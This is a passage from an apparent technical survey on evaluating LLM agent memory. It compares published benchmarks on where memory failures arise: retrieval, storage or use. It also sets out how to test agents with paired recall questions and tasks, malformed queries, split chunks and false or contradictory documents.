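Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, also blame retrieval, using a different method. On LoCoMo's answerable questions, they tested all nine combinations of three ways of writing memories and three ways of searching them. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers from the top five records. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

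| What the store holds | Similarity search | Keyword search | Both, re-ranked by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks of three turns | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts, as in Mem0 | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries, as in MemGPT | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Average | 73.4 | 57.1 | 77.2 |

Average scores for the three search methods differ by up to 20 points. Yuan and colleagues put the effect of how memories are written at only 3 to 8 points and conclude that retrieval matters far more. Their table is less clear, since the best and worst ways of writing memories are 13.3 points apart with keyword search. If keyword search is excluded, writing matters more than retrieval. Moving from similarity search to the combined search gains 3 to 5 points, while storing raw chunks instead of summaries gains almost 8. Similarity search is the usual default, so a developer who already uses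 it might gain more by changing what the agent stores.

For each question, the researchers also compared an answer written with the retrieved records to one written without memory. A judge labelled the effect of memory as beneficial, harmful, ignored (the answer stayed the same) or neutral (the answer changed but was no more or less correct). With raw chunks and the combined search, memory was beneficial for 79.0% of questions and ignored for 6.6%. With extracted facts and keyword search, it was beneficial for 46.2% and ignored for 29.2%.

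The label "ignored" can be misleading because a sensible model will answer "I don't know" with or without memory if the search returns nothing useful. The tester therefore has to read the retrieved records before concluding that the model failed to use good evidence. Comparing the two answers is still a quick way to find questions that the model can answer without memory.

The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by cause. Depending on the combination, retrieval failures affected 11.4% to 46.3% of questions, while failures to use what the search had found affected 3.9% to 8.1%. But their retrieval failures include facts that the agent never stored, which *EvalMem* would count as encoding defects. Comparing storage methods under the combined search gives a rough way to separate these defects from search failures. Raw chunks leave nothing out, and their retrieval failure rate was 11.4%.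 The rate was 15.1% for extracted facts and 18.2% for summaries, so writing to memory may account for about 4 and 7 points of those rates, respectively.

### Inspecting the store directly

Testers who diagnose only wrong answers miss errors in the store that a capable model happens to overcome. Suppose the assistant has saved both 48 Mill Lane and 5 Quay Street as the client's current address, each with a date. A good model may compare the dates and pick the newer address, which is correct. The test then passes, although the assistant will give the wrong address as soon as a search returns only the older record.

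Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Downstream QA*, therefore check the store itself. Their benchmark, FEB-30, contains 30 scripts that specify how a fact should develop over a series of emails, meeting notes and other documents. Models write the documents from the scripts. After the agent has read each document, the tester compares the store with the claims that it should now support:

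Claim coverage = claims supported by some stored record ÷ claims expected

After the June email, the assistant's store might need to support four claims: the new address, its start date, the previous address and its end date. If it supports three of them, coverage is 75%. The benchmark also measures how often the store changes when a document contains new information and when it only repeats old information.

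In the one memory system tested, the scores from inspection and from ordinary questions differed by 16 points on average, and by more than 15 points in 44% of the scripts. The system chose the right operation, such as creating, updating or reinforcing a memory, 20% of the time, which is roughly the rate expected from picking at random among four or five options.

These figures shouldn't be taken as typical, because Toma and colleagues designed some scripts so that the store would be wrong while the answer was right, or the reverse. Their inspection score also averages over every step of a script, while the questions depend on the final state. A store that recovered from an early mistake would therefore show a gap even if both measurements were perfect.

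Coverage also misses outdated records unless the tester checks for them separately. A store holding both the old and new addresses gets full marks because it supports the claim about the new one. Similarly, the update measure as defined requires the store to change, but not to change correctly. A tester with a list of addresses and their dates can avoid both problems by checking, after each email, that the store gives the correct address, and no other, as current.

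### Why the studies blame different stages

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies label the same fault. Applied to four possible faults in the office assistant, their definitions give these results:

| What went wrong | Zhu and colleagues | *EvalMem* | Yuan and colleagues | Inspection of the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant never saved the new address | Writing | Encoding | Retrieval | Fail |
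| It saved the address, but the search missed it | Retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval | Pass |
| The address came eighth of ten, and the model overlooked it but succeeds when given only relevant records | Retrieval | Retrieval | Use | Pass |
| The address was missing, and the model would also have misread the email | Use | Encoding and generation | Retrieval | Fail |

The two groups would also disagree about the bank question. The plain search returned the message about ZephyrBank, so Yuan and colleagues would call the wrong answer a failure of use. Zhu and colleagues call it a retrieval failure because the model answered correctly once it had the missing context.

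The systems also differ in how much information they lose. In tests by Zhu and colleagues covering 50 sessions, stores of raw messages lost no facts. Mem0 lost between 8% and 24%, depending on the model that wrote the memories, and a running summary limited to 2% of the history's length lost between 22% and 88%. Researchers will therefore tend to trace failures to writing when they test tightly limited summaries, and to retrieval when they test systems that keep nearly everything.

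The number of errors at the use stage depends on the answer model and the difficulty of the questions. Zhu and colleagues asked direct questions with one-word or one-number answers, and a strong model given the full history got 99% of them right. On LongMemEval's harder questions, GPT-4o made many more mistakes even when it was given the gold evidence.

Changing the model can help locate a fault. When GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-4o-mini, accuracy after 50 sessions rose from 8% to 94% for an agent that read the full history, but only from 58% to 62% for one that used the plain search. The older model could not handle the long history, so a better model solved most of the problem. The plain search failed to return some of the messages the agent needed, so a better model helped little.

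Based on these results, retrieval is the best stage to check first in a system that keeps most of what it reads. The results don't justify assuming that retrieval is at fault in every system, especially one that summarises heavily. A tester would learn more about their own agent by running the ladder on a few dozen wrong answers than from any of the published averages.

### From symptom to repair

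The likely stages below are starting points, and the confirming test should show which one failed. Any repair needs testing on new questions and on some the agent previously got right.

| Symptom | Likely stage | Confirming test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant says it doesn't know the new address | Writing or retrieval | Search the store using the gold answer as well as the question | If the fact is absent, save more detail or keep the original messages. If it is present, combine keyword and similarity search |
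| It gives the previous address | Writing or retrieval | Check whether the store holds the new address, then whether the search returned it | Date each record, mark old values as superseded and rank current ones first |
| It gives another client's address | Writing or retrieval | Supply all the relevant stored records. If the answer is still wrong, supply the original emails | Put the client's name in every record, or restrict the search to that client |
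| It counts one move instead of two | Retrieval, or writing if a move is missing | Supply every stored record of a move | Search again for further evidence, or keep a running list of moves |
| The right record is in the context but the answer is wrong | Retrieval if there is clutter, otherwise use | Supply only the relevant records, then only the gold evidence | Return fewer records and put the best first. If the model still fails, use a better one |
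| It invents a reason for leaving Mill Lane | Any stage | Ask without memory, then look for a made-up reason in the store and in the search results | If it guesses without memory, tighten the instruction to abstain. Otherwise, correct the false record or filter out misleading ones |
| It forgets early facts as the history grows | Writing if the facts have gone, otherwise retrieval | Compare saved copies of the store from different dates | Keep the originals alongside summaries. If the facts are still there, improve the ranking |
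| The answer is right but the store holds two current addresses | Writing, hidden by the answer model | Compare the store with the dated list after each email | Correct the update step, even though the recall score is good |

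## Whether recall scores predict performance in tasks

A recall question tells the assistant what to remember. If someone asks "What is the client's current address?", the assistant knows that it needs an address and whose. In ordinary use, a colleague is more likely to write "Send the client the signed contract." The contract has 12 Station Road printed at the top, so the assistant can address the envelope without searching its memory. If the client has since moved, the contract could go to the old address even though the assistant could answer the direct question correctly.

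A task can also depend on a memory that has little in common with the request. Suppose the client once mentioned that the Quay Street office is closed on Fridays, and on a Thursday a colleague asks the agent to send the client the contract by next-day courier. A search for the client's address would find 5 Quay Street but might well miss the note about Fridays.

Recall scores could therefore overstate how well an agent will do in tasks, or rank agents in the wrong order. There is strong evidence that they overstate performance, but the evidence on ranking is mixed.

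### MemoryArena and the fall to 40–60%

*MemoryArena* has 701 tasks, each made of linked subtasks that the agent does in separate sessions. In the travel tasks, one person's itinerary is fixed, and five to eight others join the trip with their own requests. For example, Noah wants a dinner that costs at least 10% more than Zoey's lunch. Her lunch cost $72, so his dinner must cost at least $79.20, but an agent using MemGPT's memory chose a restaurant at $74. Other tasks involve buying products that work together, searching the web under a growing list of conditions, and working through the steps of a research proof.

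Du writes that models with near-perfect LoCoMo scores fall to 40–60% in MemoryArena. That range doesn't appear as a result in the current version of the MemoryArena paper, where 13 systems completed between 9% and 20% of tasks on average. This average gives the 20 physics tasks as much weight as the 270 travel tasks. If every task counts equally, the range is about 2% to 11%. Du may have used an earlier version of the paper. Du's survey also reports that replacing a memory agent with one that reads the full history cut task completion from over 80% to about 45%. The current version doesn't support this either, since external memory did not consistently beat reading the full history in its experiments.

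The paper also gives no LoCoMo scores for its 13 systems. It describes current agents as near-saturated on LoCoMo, but it can't show how much any system's score dropped between the two tests.

Nor are the low scores mainly evidence of bad memory. In a further experiment, the researchers gave agents the correct results of earlier subtasks and short notes on how to do the work. Success rose from 1% to about 3% in shopping, from 0% to 5% in travel, from 6% to 11% in web search and from 26% to 42% in mathematics. Most tasks still failed. (These figures aren't a true ceiling, since an agent with plain keyword search managed 28% in web search.)

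An agent can also fail by remembering a wrong guess and not dropping it, as happened in one of the failed searches. The first clue described someone who took a first degree at one university and later degrees at another. The agent chose Barack Obama, who fits that clue, as do many other people. After several more clues, including one about a paper whose fourth author had won a geobiology award, it still answered "Barack Hussein Obama II" and gave its confidence as 95%.

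Some of the tasks are too hard to be useful for comparing memory systems. All 13 systems scored zero for complete travel plans. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran the travel tasks with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and gave credit for each constraint a plan met, but every memory design scored between 2.6% and 4.0%.

Linked tasks remain difficult for much stronger models. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 series of five work assignments, where later ones build on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. These scores depend on professional skill as well as memory, so they don't show how much an agent would gain from better memory.

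### Memories that fill in a form

*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more narrowly whether an agent can call a software tool and fill in its fields with values from past sessions. The researchers began with complete tool calls whose values came from the history, then had a model write requests that left those values out, such as "book that flight". Another model tried to reconstruct each call from the request alone, and the researchers kept the request only if that model failed. The benchmark has 400 tasks. People who checked a sample of 200 judged that 91.3% depended on memory.

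The agent's F1 score for the field values was 10.0 with no retrieval, 30.7 with the best search method and 53.8 with the correct memories supplied. The best search method achieved less than half of the gain possible from retrieval, and perfect search would still have left many fields wrong. In another test, where the agent had only one tool to choose from, 18% of calls were correct in every field.

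Shen and colleagues sort the failures into five types. The examples here are for the contract.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence not found | The search doesn't return the email about Quay Street |
| Evidence found but unused | The email is in the context, but the address field says 12 Station Road |
| Invented default | Nobody chose a delivery service, and the assistant enters "express" instead of the tool's standard setting |
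| Damaged value | The assistant drops a character from the postcode |
| Wrong tool | The assistant emails the contract instead of posting it |

Inventing a default value in a task is like wrongly answering an abstention question, because in both cases the assistant fills a gap it should have left alone. Agents made more mistakes on fields whose values were missing from the history than on fields whose values were in it.

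With weak memory systems, most failures happened because the agent didn't find the evidence. This was still the most common error with stronger systems, but a much larger share of failures happened because the agent found the evidence and didn't use it. A tester who fixes the search should therefore expect some tasks to keep failing for this second reason. The comparison used memory systems running on Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so it doesn't show how the errors change as the models themselves improve.

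### Requests that don't mention the past

An agent asked to "book that flight" can at least tell that there is an earlier flight to look for. In LoCoMo-Plus, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Locomo-Plus*, the request gives no such hint. For example, a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want to avoid distractions. Much later, they ask whether to start a television series that everyone is talking about. A good answer takes the exam into account. The researchers removed pairs in which the request resembled the earlier remark, then inserted the rest into LoCoMo's long dialogues.

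Unlike *MemoryArena*, they ran the same systems on both tests. These are some of the results:

| System | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full history | 71.8 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o, full history | 63.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o with A-Mem | 59.6 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o with similarity search | 45.3 | 15.6 |

All 17 systems scored far lower on LoCoMo-Plus than on LoCoMo, but their order hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The system with the best LoCoMo score was also the best at handling unstated constraints. Much of this agreement is probably because stronger models tend to do better on both tests. The three dedicated memory systems all used GPT-4o and scored within 2.5 points of each other on each test, so the scores are of little help in choosing between them.

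Gemini 2.5 Pro usually failed to apply the remark about the exam even when the full history was in its context, so search isn't the only obstacle. Some of these failures may be debatable, because suggesting one episode after a day's revision is reasonable advice.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, make the connection depend on outside knowledge. A user mentions owning a cat, and weeks later asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are poisonous to cats, but neither message says so. Their benchmark, InMind, has 125 facts of this kind, each with a direct question and an indirect request. Each fact appears in the middle of a long history, with 38 more sessions before the test. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers under four conditions:

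| What the model had | Direct question | Indirect request |
|---|---|---|
| One of six memory systems | 76.0–100% | 3.2–14.4% |
| Similarity search over raw messages, better embedding model | 97.6% | 16.0% |
| A profile of up to 200 lines, always in the prompt | 98.4% | 68.8% |
| The needed fact in the prompt | Not tested | 84.0% |

The model could usually make the connection when the fact was in its context. However, the six memory systems retrieved the fact into context for at most 12.0% of the indirect requests. A search for flower arrangements, for example, doesn't match a message about a cat. A-RAG, an agentic system that could search up to fifteen times, scored no more than 7.2%. To find the fact, it would have had to infer that cats were relevant before searching for them.

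Here, direct recall hardly predicted how the 15 retrieval set-ups ranked on indirect requests, with a rank correlation of only about 0.3 between the two scores. Keyword search answered 53.6% of the direct questions and A-Mem answered all of them, yet both scored 9.6% on the indirect requests.

Even the 14.4% overstates how often memory helped. MemoryOS, which got that score, passed 18 of the 125 requests, but the fact was in its context for only nine. At least nine passes therefore came without the fact, perhaps through general caution or a mistake by the judge, which was also GPT-5-mini. InMind doesn't penalise unnecessary warnings, so an assistant that warned every user about every possible risk would score fairly well.

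InMind also gives little evidence of how often this problem arises in ordinary use. Li, Du and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the request resembled the fact too closely. In the remaining tasks, the request gives the search nothing to match. "Send the client the contract" is an easier case, because a search for the client's name may well find the new address. The note about Fridays is closer to InMind's tasks. Keeping it in a permanent profile would help, but an assistant with hundreds of clients can't fit every client's habits into 200 lines.

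### The case for plain recall questions

Plain questions have practical advantages. They need only a search and an answer, while a MemoryArena task takes an average of 57 steps. The 13 systems tested averaged about 4 to 13 minutes per task, and each mathematics or physics task took an expert 8 to 10 hours to write. There are only 20 physics tasks, so one lucky success adds five percentage points to the score.

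Task scores are also harder to diagnose. MemoryArena's current version appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer suspected that the benchmark mostly measured weak search, and another asked for separate error figures for retrieval, updating and use. He, Wang and colleagues replied to the first that retrieval, reasoning and action are inherently coupled in an agent. That describes real work fairly, but it doesn't help a developer find which part to repair.

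Comparing results between papers is no easier for tasks than for questions. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) does not use the published scores of another system, DeMem, as a baseline, because DeMem was run with a different model and configuration.

Recall questions can also cover logs of tool calls or work, and *MemoryArena* lists several benchmarks that ask such questions, including AgentLongBench. These logs are closer than conversations to what a working agent stores, but the agent still learns from the question what to look for.

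A wrong answer to a direct question suggests that the assistant will also fail tasks that depend on the same fact. If it can't give a client's address when asked, for example, it is unlikely to use that address unprompted. A correct answer is much weaker evidence that the assistant will succeed, because a task also requires it to identify which facts are relevant. It makes sense to use questions to find missing facts with little effort, then use tasks to check whether the assistant uses the facts it can recall.

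### Pairing each question with a task

A paired test uses each fact twice, once in a direct question and once in a task that can't succeed without it.

| Fact | Question | Task | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client has moved to 5 Quay Street | What is the client's current address? | Send the client the signed contract, which shows 12 Station Road | The address field says 5 Quay Street |
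| The Quay Street office is closed on Fridays | Which day is the client's office closed? | On a Thursday, send the contract by next-day courier | The assistant arranges delivery for another day or raises the problem |

The tester should mark the task by what the assistant did, such as the address it entered in the courier's form. A simulated courier service is enough. The tester should run the question and the task in separate sessions, each with its own copy of the memory store, so that the assistant can't carry an answer from one to the other.

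Three further runs make the results easier to interpret:

- Run the task with no memory. If the assistant still succeeds, the task doesn't test memory and needs rewriting.
- Run it with the fact in the prompt. If the assistant fails, the problem is probably in its planning or its general knowledge, and better memory won't help.
- Run a similar task in which the fact makes no difference, such as a courier booked on Monday for Tuesday. The assistant shouldn't delay the parcel or give a warning about Fridays.

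Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs and gets these results:

| | Task right | Task wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Question right** | 58 | 27 |
| **Question wrong** | 4 | 11 |

The recall score is 85% and the task score is 62%. The assistant used 58 of the 85 facts it could recall, or 68% (95% interval about 58% to 78%). The 68% is worth reporting because two agents with the same recall score can differ greatly in how often they use what they remember. A single pair can be misclassified by chance, so the tester should repeat the pairs before drawing conclusions about particular facts.

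**Both right.** Memory probably worked, provided that the task failed in the run without memory.

If the assistant answers the recall question correctly but fails the task, the fact is in the store and a direct search can find it. The tester should check the task's log to see whether the fact reached the context. If it didn't, the assistant either never searched or searched for the wrong thing, and the tester can fix this by changing its search instructions or keeping the fact permanently in context. If the fact was there, the assistant failed to use it. For example, if 9 of the 27 failed tasks still fail with the fact in the prompt, better memory could fix at most 18.

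When the assistant gets the recall question wrong but the task right, it may have guessed the address or copied it from a recent invoice. The question or its gold answer may also be faulty. The tester shouldn't count these four cases as memory successes until they can trace the address to its source in the log.

When the assistant gets both the question and the task wrong, it probably never stored the fact or can't find it. The tester can use the oracle ladder to locate the fault by rerunning only the question, which is quicker than rerunning the task. Once the assistant answers the question correctly, the tester should run the task again, because it may still fail, which would move the pair into the group of 27.

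## Testing with malformed queries and degraded documents

The recall questions and tasks described so far give the assistant clean requests and undamaged documents. In a real office, someone mistypes the client's name, a scanner loses half an invoice, and last year's price list sits in the folder next to this year's. To find out what such accidents cost, a tester damages one thing at a time and compares the result with the undamaged version. (Documents written by an attacker need different tests.)

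### A clean twin for every damaged item

The tester starts with questions and tasks that the assistant gets right, since a fault can't do much visible damage to an item it already fails. The tester then makes copies of each original, called the clean twin, and adds one type of fault at increasing severity, while keeping the memory store, documents and model the same. For example, "Where should the contract go?" might have typos in 10% of its words in one copy and 25% in the next.

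Choosing only items that the assistant got right creates a bias, because some of them passed by luck and would fail a second time with no damage at all. The tester should therefore run the clean twins again alongside the damaged copies and measure the loss from that repeat. These results for 200 questions are invented:

| Outcome | Clean repeat | Typos in 10% of words | Typos in 25% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
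| Correct | 186 | 168 | 122 |
| Corrected after a further search | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| Asked or abstained | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Confidently wrong | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| Crashed | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the clean repeat, the assistant answered 192 of the 200 questions correctly. It got 10 fewer right with light typos, a loss of 5 points, and 44 fewer with heavy typos, a loss of 22 points. Without the repeat, the tester would have reported losses of 9 and 26 points. Both losses are paired differences, so they need the same kind of interval as a comparison between two systems.

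The five outcomes are worth separating because some do much more harm than others. A further search takes a few seconds and a question to the user takes about a minute, but a confident wrong answer sends the contract to the wrong building. "Crashed" should include runs that hit a time limit or produce output the next program can't read. The test also needs someone to answer the assistant's questions, such as a simulated user who supplies a missing detail only when asked. Otherwise, a run in which the assistant asks a sensible question will look like an unfinished task.

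The damage must also leave the right answer unchanged. If someone types client 4071 instead of 4017, and client 4071 exists, an assistant that posts the contract to client 4071 has followed the instructions it received. A simple check is to show a person only the damaged copy and ask what it means. If they can't tell, the assistant should respond to that copy by asking for clarification.

### Messages that contain no question

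Sometimes no answer can be right, and the tester has to decide before the run what the assistant should do instead.

| Message | Right outcome | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A blank email | Ask what the sender wants | The assistant acts on an earlier request |
| A line of random characters | Ask, and save nothing | It reports whatever its search happened to return |
| "Please change the client's address to" | Ask for the address | It makes one up or deletes the old one |
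| 300 pages of forwarded mail with no request | Ask what to do with them | It carries out an old request from somewhere in the thread |
| 300 pages of forwarded mail with a question in the last line | Answer, or say that the message is too long to read | It answers from the part that fitted |
| "Wohin should the Vertrag go?" (German and English mixed) | 5 Quay Street | It says it has no record, because the search missed |
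| "Whre shuold the contrct go?" | 5 Quay Street | It asks for clarification that it doesn't need |

Meaningless messages are risky for an agent with memory because a similarity search usually returns the nearest records whatever the query. The answer model then receives real memories but no question, and it may build a plausible reply from them. The tester should also compare the memory store before and after each run, because if the assistant saves "the client's address is 5 Qu" from a broken message, it can give a wrong answer to a well-formed request weeks later.

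Testers can move the question in a very long message from the end to the middle and then to the start. If the assistant answers only when the question is in one of these positions, the software may be cutting out part of the message.

The last two rows are there to catch an assistant that meets every message with "Could you clarify?"

### Typos, padding and vague wording

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested milder damage. A program replaced letters with their keyboard neighbours in 10% or 25% of a question's words, leaving common words such as "the" alone. GPT-4o made three other kinds of variant by adding superfluous detail to the question, making it more formal or making it vaguer. The team produced five versions of each question for each kind of damage.

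The table shows recall@5, in per cent, for an embedding search (BGE) and a keyword search (BM25). HotpotQA questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and BioASQ questions are biomedical.

| Version of the question | HotpotQA, embedding | HotpotQA, keyword | BioASQ, embedding | BioASQ, keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.8 | 60.8 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| More formal | 69.3 | 54.2 | 34.8 | 37.9 |
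| Padded | 66.9 | 44.7 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| Vaguer | 64.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 33.4 |
| Typos, 10% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 30.4 | 35.9 |
| Typos, 25% | 47.8 | 41.9 | 27.8 | 29.9 |

Padding hurt keyword search much more than embedding search, probably because every extra word is something else to match. Which method withstood typos better depended on the dataset. With light typos, keyword search lost 6.5 points on HotpotQA and embedding search lost 8.9, but on BioASQ keyword search lost 9.3 and embedding search lost 5.6. A tester therefore shouldn't choose a search method based on Perçin and colleagues' conclusion that keyword search withstands typos better.

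Most of the harm from typos happened in the search. When the team gave the answer models the right documents directly, the models mostly recovered, especially at the 10% level. Padding, however, caused large losses on BioASQ even with the right documents in the prompt, so there the models were misreading the question. Running damaged questions through the oracle ladder would show which of these problems an agent has.

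The severity labels need some care because, in the study's printed example, the 10% and 25% versions of an eight-word question about the Cannes film festival each contain one misspelt word. The tester should record how many words changed and which ones, since a typo in the client's name matters more than one in "should". The vaguer questions aren't a pure test of robustness, because the prompt told GPT-4o to make them unclear. The right response to some of them would be to ask for clarification, which a recall score doesn't measure.

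These pipelines searched once, with the user's own words, and their answer models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. An agent that writes its own search terms can correct "contrct" before it searches, or search again afterwards, so its losses should be smaller.

A query can also lack detail without containing a mistake. *RAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that finds similar past cases for technical support staff. The queries were built from a case's opening message, the first 30% of its messages, or the first 60%. RAFT found a matching past case 84.2% of the time with only the opening message and 88.8% with the first 60%. The rates for plain RAG were 67.3% and 76.9%, so the missing detail reduced its success rate by about twice as much. RAFT stores each old case as a series of stages, so an early complaint can match the early stage of an old case. The main test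 cases were synthetic, but a small set of 30 groups of real software issues showed a similar pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also added off-topic text, typos and deletions to their queries, and reported that RAFT lost less accuracy than plain RAG. RAFT still lost some accuracy, so a tester making a decision about their own system needs to know the size of each loss relative to the unaltered query.

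### Answers cut in half

An agent's own software can damage an intact document when splitting it into chunks for indexing. If a split falls between "Deliver to:" and the address beneath it, a search for the delivery address may return the heading without the address.

If the software cuts every C tokens and the evidence is L tokens long, starting at a random point, the chance that a cut falls inside it is:

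(L − 1) ÷ C

If chunks are 600 tokens long, the chance that 60 tokens of evidence will be split between chunks is 59 ÷ 600, or about 10%. For 150 tokens of evidence, it is about 25%. If neighbouring chunks share v tokens, the chance that no chunk contains all the evidence falls to (L − 1 − v) ÷ (C − v), where L is the length of the evidence and C is the length of a chunk, both in tokens. The chance is zero once v reaches L − 1. An overlap of 30 tokens reduces the 10% to about 5%.

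Splitting at natural boundaries also helps. In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) made chunks of about 600 tokens but never split a paragraph or a table, and kept each table's title with its contents. Text can also be cut after the search. Perçin and colleagues passed only the first 100 words of each retrieved document to the answer model, so the model could miss the answer even when the search found the right document.

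Finding chunking losses takes little compute because the test doesn't need a model. The tester checks whether each piece of gold evidence appears whole in at least one chunk, and lists those that don't. Repeating the questions that rely on the listed evidence, with the pieces rejoined, shows how many answers the agent got wrong because of the splitting. The agent will still answer some questions correctly from split evidence, because a search may return both halves.

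### False, contradictory and irrelevant documents

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) turned exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, into short reference articles that contain the answer. A model then wrote twelve damaged versions of each article, one for every combination of four faults and three severities (subtle, moderate and obvious). The full collection had 182,546 documents. A filter limited each search to one kind of document, so the search method and the collection stayed the same throughout.

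The table gives the percentage of 700 questions that each model answered correctly, averaged here over the three severities for each fault.

| Documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Wrong answer substituted | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
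| Contradiction added | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Error in a number | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Off-topic filler | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |

The five models score within 1.4 points of each other on clean documents but differ by up to 47 points when a wrong answer is substituted. A tester who used only clean documents would have no reason to prefer one model over another.

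Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3% with no documents and 94.0% with documents that supposedly contained only filler. It could hardly have gained 52 points from text without answers, so most of those documents must still have contained them. This may explain why Yang and colleagues found that irrelevant material does little harm. The number errors also left the correct option's label in place. The tests of these two mild faults therefore show that models can find an answer in a damaged document, but not what happens when the answer is gone.

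Severity made little difference for substituted answers, with every model scoring within two points on the subtle and obvious versions. For contradictions, models often scored lowest at moderate severity. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% at that level and about 56% at the other two. A model assigned these severities and nobody checked them against human judgement, so "moderate" may simply have produced more persuasive text. A tester can avoid this problem by defining severity as something countable, such as the share of documents with the wrong address.

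When the search could return any version of a document, about 79% of what it returned was damaged, yet Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 95.0% and the weakest model scored 74.7%. But only two of the four faults put a wrong answer in the document, so if the search returned all four about equally often, roughly 60% of the returned documents still supported the right answer. A mixed collection therefore measures how well a model follows the majority, and its score shouldn't be used as an estimate of worst-case performance.

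The test also forced every model to choose A, B, C or D, so it can't distinguish a model that believed the false document from one that would have asked for help.

### When every search goes wrong

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, did the same kind of experiment on agents that search repeatedly. A fixed set of damaged documents wouldn't work well here, because each agent asks for different things. They therefore replaced the search tool with a model that writes one document in response to each query. The tester sets three dials, each from 0% to 100%:

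- Trustworthiness is whether the source looks credible. An untrustworthy document has a web address from a list of misleading and fake sites, and the text reads accordingly.
- Relevance is whether the document concerns the query or some unrelated question.
- Factuality is whether its claims are true.

At 50% factuality, for example, each search has an even chance of returning a false document. The experiment lowered one setting at a time and left the others at 100%. It covered 12 agents and 400 questions, with a limit of 100 searches per question. On average, agents answered 66% correctly with good documents, 57% with one setting at 50% and 30% with one setting at zero. Their computing costs nearly doubled over that range.

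The agents failed in quite different ways, which an accuracy score would have hidden:

| Agent | Fault | Outcome | Good documents | Dial at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Irrelevant | Confidently wrong | 19.5% | 79.2% |
| SpiqaDR | Irrelevant | Abstained | 8.5% | 38.0% |
| AutoRefine | Irrelevant | No readable answer | 18.2% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | Untrustworthy source | Abstained | 14.0% | 22.5% |
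| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Untrustworthy source | Ran out of searches | 32.0% | 62.7% |

False documents were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR abstained in 38.0% of runs when nothing it found was relevant, but in only 15.2% when everything it found was relevant but false. An invoice for the right company with the wrong address is harder to dismiss than an invoice for another company because it appears to answer the question.

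Search-R1 stayed between 78% and 80% correct however disreputable the sources looked. This does not establish robustness, because the claims in those documents were true, and an agent that ignored how reliable its sources looked would get the same result. To find out whether ignoring reliability does harm, a tester has to give the agent documents that look unreliable and are also false. DeepStress did not test this combination because it never degraded two properties at once.

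Rousseau and colleagues also propose a score that gives credit for sensible abstention. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong or unreadable one earns 0. Abstaining, or running out of searches, earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the product of the actual shares of trustworthy, relevant and factual documents. If half the documents are false but all are trustworthy and relevant, ρ is 0.5 and abstaining earns 0.5. If any of the three shares is zero, abstaining earns 1, so an agent that never answered would get a perfect score. GPT-5-mini at high effort scored 0.96 in this setting but only 0.63 with good documents, mostly because it kept searching until it hit the limit. A high score on degraded documents is therefore informative only alongside the score on clean ones.

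The simulated documents are easier to judge than real ones because the true ones share the same evidence and the false ones don't agree with each other. An agent that searches several times can therefore look for the claim that recurs. In real documents, outdated facts tend to agree with each other. For example, every invoice in the office folder from before March shows the old address, 12 Station Road. A realistic test should include some outdated facts that agree.

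In 13 of 69 judgements, human annotators found errors in documents that were meant to be true, so the simulator may have caused some of the wrong answers at the 100% setting.

### Right answers from wrong evidence

When factuality is set to zero, every relevant document DeepStress supplies is false. Even so, GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and every agent managed at least 10%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of obscure questions that models are unlikely to have seen in training, accuracy fell almost to zero. Rousseau and colleagues suspected that the models already knew many of the HotpotQA answers. They repeated the questions without search and found the same pattern.

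A right answer from wrong evidence can therefore mean that the agent noticed the error or that it had learned the answer in training. An agent that relies on what it learned in training looks robust on a public benchmark but may have no defence against errors in documents about a little-known client. Rousseau and colleagues recommend always including a no-search run for comparison when testing search agents on HotpotQA.

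RARE takes almost the opposite view of the same behaviour. Its rules for a robust answer depend on what the model knows:

| Without documents, the model is | The documents contain the answer | The documents don't contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | It should stay right | It should stay right |
| Wrong | It should give the right answer | It should say that the answer isn't available |

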